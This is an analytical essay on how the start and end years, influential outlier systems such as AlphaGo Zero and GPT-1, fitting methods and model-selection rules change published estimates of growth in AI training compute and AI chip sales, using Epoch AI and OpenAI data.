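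Both readings imply that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was a poor guide to compute growth after 2017, so the choice between them matters less to the disagreement with that estimate.

### Start and end years that change little

Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 removes seven of the 98 systems that Sevilla and colleagues used and changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The 95% interval widens from 5.0–6.2 to 4.9–6.7 months, because the earliest systems lie furthest from the average date.

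If the dates are evenly spread, the slope between the average point of those seven systems and that of the other 91 has a weight of about 23% in the weighted average, although the seven make up only 7% of the list. If all seven had used ten times as much compute, the doubling time would have risen to about 6.0 months. The actual doubling time stayed almost the same because the seven systems lie close to the line through the later ones, extended backwards.

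The team chose 2010 over the more common 2012, the year of AlexNet, for three reasons. Researchers were already training neural networks on GPUs, some deep networks had achieved very competitive results, and leading speech-recognition groups were turning to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. These reasons don't depend on the fitted slope, so the team is less likely to have picked the year to get a particular result. The two start years give nearly the same rate, so readers who disagree about when deep learning began can still use the same estimate.

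Starting the window much earlier would change the estimated growth rate. For the 19 systems from 1952 to 2009, the doubling time is 21.3 months. A window starting in 1990, for example, would combine two decades of slow growth with a decade of fast growth, so its slope would not match the growth rate of either period.

The start year also made little difference in Epoch AI's analysis of why the training compute of the largest models has grown. Epoch fitted separate trends to the speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of training, and got growth of 1.4×, 1.7× and 1.5× a year. Training compute grew 4.2× a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. The three factors multiply to only 3.6× because different models lack data for different factors. Starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019 gave very similar results overall. The main exception was chip speed, which grew 1.6× a year from 2017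 but 1.4× from 2018. If growth in the other two factors stayed the same, starting in 2017 instead of 2018 would raise the share of growth that comes from faster chips from about 27% to 33%.

Moving the last year has also had little effect on long windows. The training compute of notable models grew 4.4× a year from 2010 to February 2022, 4.1× to May 2024 and 4.7× to September 2025, or doubling times of 5.6, 5.9 and 5.4 months. Epoch AI also added many systems between these fits, so even these small differences may not come from the later end dates. The publication date of an estimate doesn't always show when its data end. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) gives growth of 4.1× a year since 2010, but it is probably repeating Epoch AI's estimate from data up to May 2024, not reporting a new fit with another year of data.

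A stable long-run rate is only weak evidence about current growth, because the last year has little effect on a fit to a long window. Suppose that systems are evenly spread over time and that compute grows 4× a year for 14 years, then stops growing. If growth stopped $d$ years ago and the whole window is $T$ years long, the fitted slope falls by a fraction of roughly $3(d/T)^2$, as long as $d$ is much shorter than $T$. After one year without growth, the fit to all 15 years still gives 3.9× a year. After three, the fit to all 17 years gives 3.6×. Real lists have more systems in recent years, so their fitted rates would fall somewhat faster, but a slowdown would still take years to show up in a fit that starts in 2010.

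### AI chip sales since 2022

In January 2026, an analysis on Epoch AI's website reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, which corresponds to growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×). In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI put the doubling time at nine months, or 2.5× a year. Their estimate covers only the period since 2024, so it leaves out growth of roughly 6× in 2023.

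Both estimates are for the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI calculated the January result with a log-linear regression on H100-equivalents sold each quarter, although it describes the result as growth in "total available computing capacity", which could be misread as the installed stock.

The quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in late January makes it possible to change the window while keeping the data the same. Adding up the sales in each quarter and refitting gives these growth rates, with doubling times in months:

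| Window | All chip makers | NVIDIA only |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 – Q3 2025 | 3.9× (6.1) | 3.3× (6.9) |
| Q4 2022 – Q4 2023 | 5.9× (4.7) | 5.8× (4.7) |
| Q1 2024 – Q3 2025 | 2.7× (8.3) | 2.7× (8.3) |

The middle row compares two quarters a year apart, and the other two rows are fitted lines. For all chip makers, moving the start from 2022 to 2024 lengthens the doubling time by about two months, even when no 2026 sales are included. Most of the difference between the January and October headlines therefore comes from leaving out the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Reading the headlines as measurements of current growth nine months apart would greatly overestimate how much sales growth slowed during 2026.

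Part of the difference in the column for all chip makers comes from missing data. Figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their sales first appear in the first quarter of that year and look like growth. Epoch AI expected this to have a minimal effect on the growth rate because these companies made up less than 10% of chip production at that point. In the late January table, however, they account for 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. NVIDIA's sales are in the table throughout. For NVIDIA alone, the difference between the long and short windows is about half as large in OOM per year, but it still changes the doubling time from 6.9 to 8.3 months.

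The table also gives 3.9× for all chip makers, where the published rate was 3.3×. The table is almost three weeks newer than the published estimate, so revisions may explain the difference. The treatment of the last quarter could also contribute. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 cover only part of NVIDIA's and Google's sales, and counting that quarter as if it were complete lowers the rate from 3.9× to 3.4×, even though the fit uses three and a half years of data.

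Growth over a single quarter is even less reliable. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. At that pace, shipments would grow sixteenfold in a year. The January table lists about 0.8 million for Google in the third quarter of 2025, so shipments grew about 2.5× over the year, almost exactly the market-wide rate.

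Two other rates look similar but measure different quantities. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips has grown 2.3× a year since 2019. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7×. A stock includes chips sold in earlier years, so its growth rate changes more slowly when sales speed up or slow down. Treating 3.3×, 2.7×, 2.5× and 2.3× as a steady decline would mix sales with stocks, and multi-year rates with single-year rates.

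Over three years, quarterly sales would multiply by 36 if they grew 3.3× a year, and by 16 if they grew 2.5× a year. The lower rate is the better starting point for a forecast, since repeating the surge of 2023 would take another sudden jump in demand. But the lower rate also depends on the last year chosen. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If Rubin sales rise quickly, a fit that includes the following year could show faster growth again.

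## How a few very large training runs steer the estimate

Changing the first or last year of a window also changes which systems lie near its edges, where one unusual system can noticeably change the slope of the trend line. The best-known cases are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind described in October 2017. They were the first models to take more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, over ten times as much as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's window and made growth look faster. In windows that start around 2016 or 2018, both programs come near the beginning and make growth look slower.

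### The effect of removing one system

Suppose an analyst fits a line to $n$ systems, removes system $i$ and fits the line again. The slope with the system, minus the slope without it, is

$$b - b_{(-i)} = \frac{(t_i - \bar t)\, e_i}{(1 - h_i)\sum (t - \bar t)^2}$$

Here $t_i - \bar t$ is the time between the system's date and the average date, and $e_i$ is the system's residual. The sum measures how far the dates spread out, as it did in the standard error. The remaining term, $h_i$, is the system's leverage:

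$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_i - \bar t)^2}{\sum (t - \bar t)^2}$$

If the estimate for system $i$ rises by 1 OOM, the fitted line rises by $h_i$ OOM at that system's date, partly because the whole line shifts up and partly because it tilts. This $h_i$ is the system's leverage. Each leverage lies between $1/n$ and 1, and together they add up to 2.

The deletion formula is easy to derive. A system that lies exactly on the line through all the others has no effect on the fit, so removing system $i$ changes the slope by the same amount as moving it onto that line. Let $D$ be the distance it has to move. The slope is a weighted sum of the heights, so the move changes it by $D\,(t_i - \bar t)/\sum (t - \bar t)^2$. Including the system shifts the fitted line towards it by $h_i D$, so the residual is $e_i = (1 - h_i) D$, which gives $D = e_i/(1 - h_i)$.

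A system's effect on the slope of the trend line depends on its distance from the line multiplied by its distance from the average date. A huge training run at the average date raises the line without changing its slope. The same run makes the line steeper if it comes late in the window and flatter if it comes early, and the effect is largest at the start and end of the window.

For $n$ systems spaced evenly over $T$ years, multiplying the last system's compute by ten raises the fitted slope by $\frac{6(n-1)}{n(n+1)T}$ OOM per year. With 98 systems over twelve years, the increase is 0.005, which hardly matters. With seven systems over six years, the increase is 0.11, which would change an estimate of 4× growth a year to 5.1×.

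### AlphaGo Zero at the end of OpenAI's window

OpenAI shows its compute calculations for eleven systems, and its reported 300,000-fold increase since AlexNet implies a twelfth value, for AlphaGo Zero. The systems include image classifiers, a speech recogniser, translation systems and game-playing programs. With release dates taken mostly from Epoch AI, these twelve values give a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI published for its full list of 15 systems. The last column gives the doubling time with only that row's system removed.

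| System | Date | FLOP | Residual (OOM) | Leverage | Doubling time without it (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Jun 2012 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.05 | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.09 | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| Visualizing CNNs | Nov 2013 | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | −0.07 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| DQN | Dec 2013 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | −2.54 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| VGG | Sep 2014 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.24 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| Seq2Seq | Sep 2014 | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.16 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
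| ResNet | Dec 2015 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | −1.07 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Dec 2015 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | −0.66 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Google's translation system | Sep 2016 | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 0.89 | 0.15 | 3.4 |
| Xception | Oct 2016 | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | −0.35 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Nov 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.21 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.04 | 0.29 | 3.7 |

AlphaGo Zero came 2.59 years after the average date, and the squared distances from that date add up to 32.9. Its effect on the slope is

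$$\frac{2.59 \times 1.04}{(1 - 0.29) \times 32.9} \approx 0.115 \text{ OOM per year}$$

Without AlphaGo Zero, the slope falls from 1.10 to 0.98 orders of magnitude per year. AlphaGo Zero used about 11 times the compute given for its date by the line fitted to all the systems, and 29 times the compute given by the line fitted to the others.

DQN, an early DeepMind program for Atari games, steepens the trend line almost as much as AlphaGo Zero does, because it used very little compute and came before the average date. Dropout and AlexNet flatten the line because both are early systems that used more compute than the line gives for their dates. AlphaGo Zero raises OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate, but without it the estimate is still almost tenfold a year. Removing DQN as well lengthens the doubling time to 4.2 months.

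The deletion formula removes one system at a time, so it can understate the combined effect of two outliers that lie close together. If an analyst removes only one, the other still pulls the fitted line upward. OpenAI's full list also includes AlphaZero, released two months after AlphaGo Zero, so removing both from that list may change the estimate more than removing AlphaGo Zero alone.

### The Go programs at the start of later windows

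Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compares the largest training runs of 2018 and 2021. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary, Lyzhov found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The two systems came out 31 months apart, which implies a doubling time of more than four years.

The stall depends almost entirely on AlphaGo Zero and its close relatives. Apart from the AlphaGo programs, the largest run in Epoch AI's table when OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018 was an image classifier trained with $8.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. GPT-3 used 36 times as much. That is about five doublings over Lyzhov's three years, or one every seven months. With the AlphaGo programs included, compute doubled less than once in the same period.

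Lyzhov also estimated that a run would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on OpenAI's trend line in 2021. The gap remains large without AlphaGo Zero. The line through all twelve systems in the table above, extended to April 2021, reaches almost 300 times GPT-3's compute, and the line without AlphaGo Zero still reaches about 40 times. Growth had fallen well below OpenAI's rate but had not nearly stopped.

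AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also affected Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models, the ten largest at any time. Epoch fitted a line whose slope could change once, and the fit placed that change at the start of 2018 (a later section covers the evidence for a real slowdown). Estimated growth after the change is 3.3× a year (90% interval 2.8× to 4.1×) with the two programs included and 4.2× a year (3.6× to 4.9×) without them. Over five years, compute would grow about 390-fold at the lower rate and 1,300-fold at the higher one.

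The two programs came out just before the line changes slope, so including them raises the line where its later part begins and makes that part less steep. If the line ends at the same height in May 2024, reducing the later growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3× a year is equivalent to raising the line's height in January 2018 by a factor of about four. The programs barely affect a single straight line fitted from 2010 to May 2024, which gives 5.26× a year with them and 5.30× without them, because they are much closer to the middle of that window.

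With the AlphaGo programs included, a line that can jump as well as change slope at the break gives growth of 4.4× a year (3.7× to 5.3×). Epoch AI's appendix shows that this line scores better on its main criterion than the one behind the 3.3× that the text presents as the best fit. The jump accommodates the high values of 2017 without flattening the later years. The 3.3× fit requires the two parts of the line to meet, and much of the apparent slowdown comes from this requirement combined with the two programs.

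### Record-setting models and the GPT series

Outliers have even more influence on a list of records, because an unusually large run also determines which later systems qualify. Sevilla and colleagues tried fitting only models that used more compute than every earlier one. For 2016 to 2022 this left seven, with a doubling time of 8.5 months and a 95% interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months. (The paper's text describes this as a one-year doubling time, but the table gives 8.5 months.)

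Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increases the number of records from seven to nine. Several models from the following years used less compute than AlphaGo Zero but more than any other earlier model, so they now count as records. The fitted line starts at $10^{21}$ FLOP instead of $4 \times 10^{21}$ but still ends at $10^{24}$, and the doubling time falls to 7.5 months.

Release date then accounts for 93% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, up from 66%. Dropping the points furthest from a line will usually improve the fit, so this increase doesn't show that removing the programs was right. The team warns against regressions on record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate them. It regards these records as better evidence about expensive attempts to beat the state of the art than about the general trend in compute.

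Epoch AI's fit to five flagship GPT models gave growth of 10.9× a year, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. This estimate depends heavily on GPT-1. In Epoch AI's current table, GPT-1 took $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in June 2018 and GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in March 2023. Refitting to the current values for GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives 11.8× a year, close to the published figure.

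GPT-1 has a leverage of 0.50 in this list, so an error in its compute estimate shifts the fitted line at its date by half as much. Removing GPT-1 lowers estimated growth from 11.8× to 6.8× a year, while removing GPT-3.5 instead raises it to 15×. GPT-1 was small even for 2018, when Google's BERT-Large used about 16 times as much compute. A line that starts with GPT-1 therefore includes OpenAI's one-time move from modest experiments to the largest training runs in the field.

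### The revised estimate for AlphaGo Zero

All these results use an estimate of more than $10^{23}$ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero's compute. Epoch AI's table now gives $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's figure implies. Neither the table nor *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, explains the change.

Arithmetic points to a difference in accounting. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that it played against itself, and its network had to run many times to choose each move. The program's final network had about 80 convolutional layers, which applied 3 × 3 filters with 256 input and 256 output channels at each of the board's 361 points. One forward pass therefore took

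$$2 \times 80 \times 3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256 \times 361 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepMind updated this network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. With the usual factor of three for training, the updates took

$$3 \times 3.4 \times 10^{10} \times 3.1 \times 10^{6} \times 2{,}048 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is exactly the value in the table. It counts the compute used to update the network but not the compute used to play the games, which was far larger. About 29 million games, with roughly 200 moves each and 1,600 network evaluations per move, come to $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is within about a factor of two of OpenAI's figure.

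Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though Epoch AI hasn't confirmed the reason. The new value looks like a narrower count, and it doesn't show that OpenAI made an error. It also fits badly with other entries. AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version of the program, is now listed with three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaStar with 170 times as much. Mixing two methods could produce such gaps, because an estimate from chips and training time can include games played on those chips, while a count of network updates leaves them out.

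The older figure is a better measure of how much computing power developers put into a training run. AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without the games it played against itself, and Epoch AI's own 2024 article counts them as part of the program's training compute. An analyst could reasonably count only the network updates, but would then need to do so for every game-playing system.

The choice greatly affects a doubling time calculated from two endpoints. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time is 5.8 months with the new value, compared with 3.3 with the old one. From AlexNet to Google's 2016 translation system, it is still 3.5 months, but it would be 5.4 without the 32-fold increase that OpenAI assumed for the production version. From AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search, Google's automated search for network designs, it is 4.1 months, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

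A fitted line depends less on any one value. Using the new figure for AlphaGo Zero lengthens the doubling time for the twelve systems from 3.3 to 4.0 months. Growth between 2012 and 2017 was therefore fast however analysts count AlphaGo Zero's games, but the exact rate depends on that count.

### Excluding outliers or keeping them

Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred frontier estimate because they aren't typical of modern machine learning. They played a game, learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and used most of their compute to generate data. This reason is sensible if the purpose is to forecast the compute of language models, because two Go programs from 2017 are weak evidence of how quickly developers could enlarge language models after 2018.

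The reason also applies to other systems. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played StarCraft II and Dota 2, learned by reinforcement learning too and used around $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2019. Epoch AI names only the two Go programs as exclusions. Removing all game-playing systems would be more consistent and would probably raise the growth rate after 2018 further, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were also large for their time and came early in that period.

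In their main fits, Sevilla and colleagues dropped systems with unusually low compute but kept those with unusually high compute. They wanted to study models that push the boundaries of machine learning, and a trend in the largest runs would mean little if some of those runs were left out. A company did use that much compute to train a Go program, so a similar run could happen again. Deleting such runs also makes the interval narrower than the history of the field justifies.

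Another problem is that the team picked out the unusual systems by eye, then chose numerical thresholds that reproduced its choices. An analyst who removes points after seeing the graph can remove the ones that spoil an expected trend, even without meaning to. A rule based on a system's purpose, chosen before fitting the line, is much safer than one based on its distance from the line. When a few systems change the estimate as much as the Go programs do, readers need the results both with and without them.

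The largest models of 2025 also affect the estimate. In Epoch AI's table, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used at least four times as much compute as any other model, and all three come near the end of the data. Since the start of 2020, 42 language models in the table have ranked among the five largest at release. A line fitted to them gives growth of 4.8× a year, close to Epoch AI's published 5×. Without the three largest, growth is 4.4×, so the current estimate depends much less on a few runs than the older frontier results did. If the largest runs of the next few years are only slightly larger, the same three models will start to lower the estimated growth rate.

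### The Theil–Sen slope

An analyst can use the Theil–Sen slope to limit the influence of extreme values without having to decide which points to delete. It is the median of the slopes between all pairs of systems with different dates.

Five systems form ten pairs, and an extreme value for one system affects only the four pairs that include it. Making that value still more extreme eventually stops changing the median. In a long list, almost 29% of the points can be arbitrarily wrong without making the median arbitrarily wrong, because just over half of all pairs still consist of two good points ($0.71^2 \approx 0.5$).

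This table compares the two methods on the twelve systems from OpenAI's window, with doubling times in months:

| List | Least squares | Theil–Sen |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Without DQN | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero 1,000 times larger | 2.7 | 3.2 |

DQN has little effect on the Theil–Sen estimate, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of systems. The estimate would also barely change if AlphaGo Zero had used 1,000 times as much compute. But removing AlphaGo Zero changes the Theil–Sen estimate more than the least-squares one. All eleven slopes between AlphaGo Zero and the other systems are at or above the median, so removing them moves the median a few places down the ranked slopes. With so few systems, the slopes near the middle are far apart, so this lowers the estimate a lot.

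Theil–Sen does even worse on the five GPT models. The slopes between pairs of models range from 0.4 to 3.1 OOM per year, and their median corresponds to growth of 16× a year. The least-squares estimate is closer to the 6.8× a year found without GPT-1. Theil–Sen is most useful for lists of dozens of systems with a few outliers. On such lists, a large gap between its slope and the least-squares slope is a good reason to look for influential points.

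## How the rule for choosing systems changes the growth rate

Epoch AI left two Go programs out of its preferred fit after seeing how they changed the fitted line. Most selection happens earlier and less visibly, in the rule that decides which systems are included, and that rule can change the estimated growth rate even more. Using the same database and years, 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest models grew 3.7× a year under its 2022 rule (90% interval 3.4× to 4.0×) and 5.3× a year under its newer one (4.9× to 5.7×). The intervals don't overlap. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 700 and the higher one by about 4,200.

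### Even rules and drifting rules

A made-up example shows how a rule can do this. Suppose developers release five systems every year. In year 0, the five take $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP to train, and each year all five values rise by half an order of magnitude. Training compute therefore grows 3.2× a year at the top, middle and bottom of the range. The table gives the average compute of the systems each rule keeps, in powers of ten.

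| Year | All five | Two largest | Five largest, then four, three, two, one | All with at least 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Fitted slope (OOM per year) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Growth per year | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10× | 1.7× |

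Keeping the two largest systems every year raises the line by 1.5 orders of magnitude but doesn't change its slope. Keeping progressively fewer systems each year makes growth look tenfold, although nothing in this field grows that fast. The fixed floor makes the line start too high and rise too slowly, because it removes three of the five systems in year 0 but only one in year 4.

The fitted growth rate is the growth rate of the field plus the rate at which the gap between the selected systems' average and the field's average widens. If the logarithms of compute follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest half of the systems lies on average $0.80\sigma$ above the field's average, and the largest tenth lies $1.75\sigma$ above it. For notable models, $\sigma$ is about 1.8 OOM. A rule that gradually changed over ten years from selecting the largest half to selecting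 the largest tenth would add 0.17 OOM per year, so a field growing 4× a year would appear to grow 5.9× a year.

A fixed compute floor clearly lowers the growth estimate in real data. *Historical Baseline*, an unreviewed analysis of Epoch AI's data on a personal website, finds growth of 6.3× a year since 2018 for all 370 models it uses. It finds 6.0× for models among the ten largest of the preceding year, but only 2.0× for the 137 models with at least $10^{23}$ FLOP. Some AI regulations use this same threshold, and Epoch AI keeps a separate list of models above it. Such a list is good for counting large models, but a trend line fitted to it badly underestimates growth.

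### The rules in use

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the chart behind the 3.4-month doubling time, covers only systems that "used a lot of compute for their time". If OpenAI had applied this condition evenly, it would have raised the line without changing its slope. But OpenAI set no threshold for "a lot", and at least one system in its analysis seems to fail the condition. DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, used less compute than eight of the other nine notable models of 2013 in Epoch AI's table. Its low value makes OpenAI's line steeper, so a stricter reading of the rule would have given slower growth.

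Notable models are a broader group, and the conditions for joining it have changed. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations or met one of their other conditions. They found these conditions hard to judge for models from 2020 onwards, so they used "a subjective selection" instead. Under Epoch AI's inclusion rules as of June 2026, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, though another Epoch AI page still lists the threshold as 1,000. A model also qualifies if its training run cost more than \$1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive run so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models that they consider equally notable.

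The cost condition probably steepens the trend. It admits models because they used a lot of compute, and few developers can have spent \$1 million on a training run in the early 2010s, when AlexNet took less than a week to train on two graphics chips. So it mostly adds large models near the end of the window. The citation condition probably steepens the trend too. A small academic model from 2025 has had hardly any time to collect 5,000 citations, compared with 14 years for a similar model from 2012, while a large commercial model can qualify immediately through its cost or number of users. The combined effect may be modest, because many large models would have qualified in other ways.

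Sevilla and colleagues chose their large-scale models by Z-value:

$$z = \frac{\log_{10} C - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of compute for systems from around the same time (within 1.5 years according to the paper's text, but two according to its table of definitions). Models from 2016 onwards counted as large-scale if $z$ was at least 0.76, a level that about 22% of systems would reach under a normal distribution. Epoch AI later applied this threshold to all years from 2010, which is the older frontier rule that gives 3.7×.

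Its replacement, the running top ten, keeps every model that was among the ten largest when it came out. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to measure growth in training costs and gives a good reason for it. If someone adds a hundred small models to the database, every nearby mean and standard deviation changes, and so does the set of models that pass a Z-value threshold, but the ten largest stay the same. A top-ten list is wrong only if the database lacks one of the large models or has a bad estimate for it, which is an advantage when the number of recorded models has tripled in two years.

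Andrew Lohn's 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data used a narrower rule, keeping only models within 10% of the previous record. Epoch AI considers this rule more sensitive to outliers. One very large training run can leave the list without new entries for more than a year. After Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra set a record of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023, no model in Epoch AI's table of notable models came within 10% of it until xAI's Grok 3, 14 months later. Fifteen models in between made the running top ten, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

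### Small early models in the running top ten

The running top ten has its own weakness at the start of the window. If the ranking begins in 2010, the first ten models qualify automatically because there aren't yet ten others to beat. In Epoch AI's table, the rule accepts all of the first 21 models and rejects none until October 2013, but in 2023 it accepts only ten of 64. As in the made-up example, the same rule becomes much stricter relative to the rest of the list.

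Ranking the early models against older ones would probably not help much, because the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting models before 2010 ends at $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, slightly below the smallest 2010 model in the table.

The Z-value rule and the running top ten differ mainly in which early models they choose. With a threshold of 0.76, the Z-value rule keeps only the three largest of the ten models from 2010 and 2011, treated as one group. It keeps 12 models from 2023, including all ten that the running top ten accepts. The early models it chooses used about eight times as much compute on average as those the running top ten chooses. A rough calculation from the early and 2023 groups gives growth of 5.3× a year for the running top ten and 4.4× for the Z-value rule. On a logarithmic scale, this difference is about half of the gap between 5.3× and 3.7×.

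Cottier and colleagues had a similar problem when estimating cost growth. Most ways of picking frontier models gave similar growth rates, but picking the models furthest above the compute trend gave slower growth. They consider the slower estimate distorted because this method imposes an artificially flat floor, which leaves out many earlier models. That is a fair criticism of the floor, but it doesn't show that the early models in the top ten belong there.

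Removing early models from the top-ten set lowers the growth estimate. Up to mid-May 2024, 116 models in the table qualify for that set, and a line fitted to them gives growth of 5.0× a year, slightly below Epoch AI's published rate because the table has changed since. Without the first ten models, the estimate is 4.8×. A second test applies the 2023 selection rate, when about one model in six qualified, to the early years. It keeps only the largest model from each of 2010, 2011 and 2012, which removes 15 of the 18 models from those years and lowers the estimate to 4.5×.

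Automatic admission raises the estimated growth rate, but it can't explain all of the difference from 3.7×. Including the small early models also may not be a mistake, since few groups were training large neural networks in 2010 and some of these systems may have been among the ten largest in the world. But Epoch AI describes its coverage of language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 as less thorough than for later years, so the list could easily be missing larger early systems. For the largest models since 2010, a range of 4.5× to 5.3× a year is a better summary than 5.3× alone.

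### Agreement between versions of one rule

Using the top seven systems instead of the top ten, for example, changes the estimated growth rate little. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20 and found fitted growth rates between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. Cottier and colleagues likewise found similar growth in costs for the top 3, 5, 10 and 20.

This check can't detect the problem with the early models. The first five models in the table enter the list whether the rule keeps the top five or the top twenty, and four of them are among the smallest in the table, so every version of the rule has the same low starting point. The versions also share most of their later models, since any model in the top five is also in the top ten and the top twenty. Because the lists overlap, the similarity of the sixteen results is much weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent.

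The Z-value thresholds are a clearer warning. Sevilla and colleagues named 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of their division, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, and tried three thresholds for 2016 to 2022:

| Threshold | Large-scale models (of 83) | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 | 7.6–21.9 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 | 7.8–19.5 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 | 8.3–22.1 |

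The differences are small, as the team said, but close agreement was likely because all 20 models above the highest threshold are also above the two lower ones. The compute of the largest language models has since grown at about twice any of these estimated rates. The team tested different thresholds for separating large models from ordinary ones, but not whether to separate them at all, which was the more doubtful choice.

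A better test compares rules that would fail for different reasons. The top ten depends on a complete record of the largest models, a Z-value depends on the smaller ones too, and a trend for a single company depends on neither in the same way. The choice of list probably has a strong effect on the result if these rules give growth rates as different as 3.7× and 5.3×, and probably doesn't if they agree.

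### Language models catching up with the frontier

Restricting a list to one type of model can produce a very high growth estimate. Epoch AI found that compute for all notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024 grew 9.5× a year (90% interval: 7.4× to 12.2×), more than twice the rate for notable models in general. For the ten largest language models, growth after mid-2020 was about 5.0× a year. A later section covers the evidence for this slowdown.

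Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started far below the frontier and caught up with it around 2020. While a group of models is catching up, its compute can grow faster than the frontier's. After that, its largest models are the frontier, and their compute can grow only as fast as developers can build and pay for bigger clusters.

The table of notable models supports this. It lists nine language models for June to December 2017, and their median compute was $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, about 1/21,000 of the largest run in the table by then. For the 14 language models from January to mid-May 2024, the median was about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or one sixth of the largest run by then. Since the gap had already narrowed to a factor of six, it can't shrink by that much again.

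But part of this catching up comes from which models the list includes. Many of the listed language models from 2017 and 2018 were small university projects that improved on a benchmark result. By 2024, the list has very few of these and contains mostly commercial models. Small language models still exist, but they have become less likely to count as notable, so the typical listed model grows faster than the typical language model overall.

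The starting date matters too. Epoch AI chose June 2017 because Google researchers published the Transformer that month, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and because Epoch had only 21 estimates for earlier language models. One of those was for Google's translation system of September 2016, which used almost 900 times as much compute as the Transformer and more than three times as much as GPT-2, released in 2019. So at least one developer had already trained a language system at the frontier, and a window starting a year earlier would have shown less catching up among the largest models.

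The choice between 9.5× and 5× growth a year greatly changes forecasts. GPT-4 used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in March 2023. Growth of 9.5× a year from there gives $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by July 2025, while 5× a year gives $9 \times 10^{26}$. Grok 4, the largest model in the table, came out that month and used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the higher rate overestimates by a factor of eight and the lower one by a factor of less than two.

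Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese models with those from elsewhere largely avoids the catch-up problem because of the order in which it applies its filters. It first selects the ten largest models of any type in each region, then keeps only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. A small language model from 2018 is therefore ranked against image classifiers and game-playing systems, and usually misses the top ten. If the filters were reversed, it would be ranked only against other language models and could easily make the top ten.

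### Missing and subjective entries

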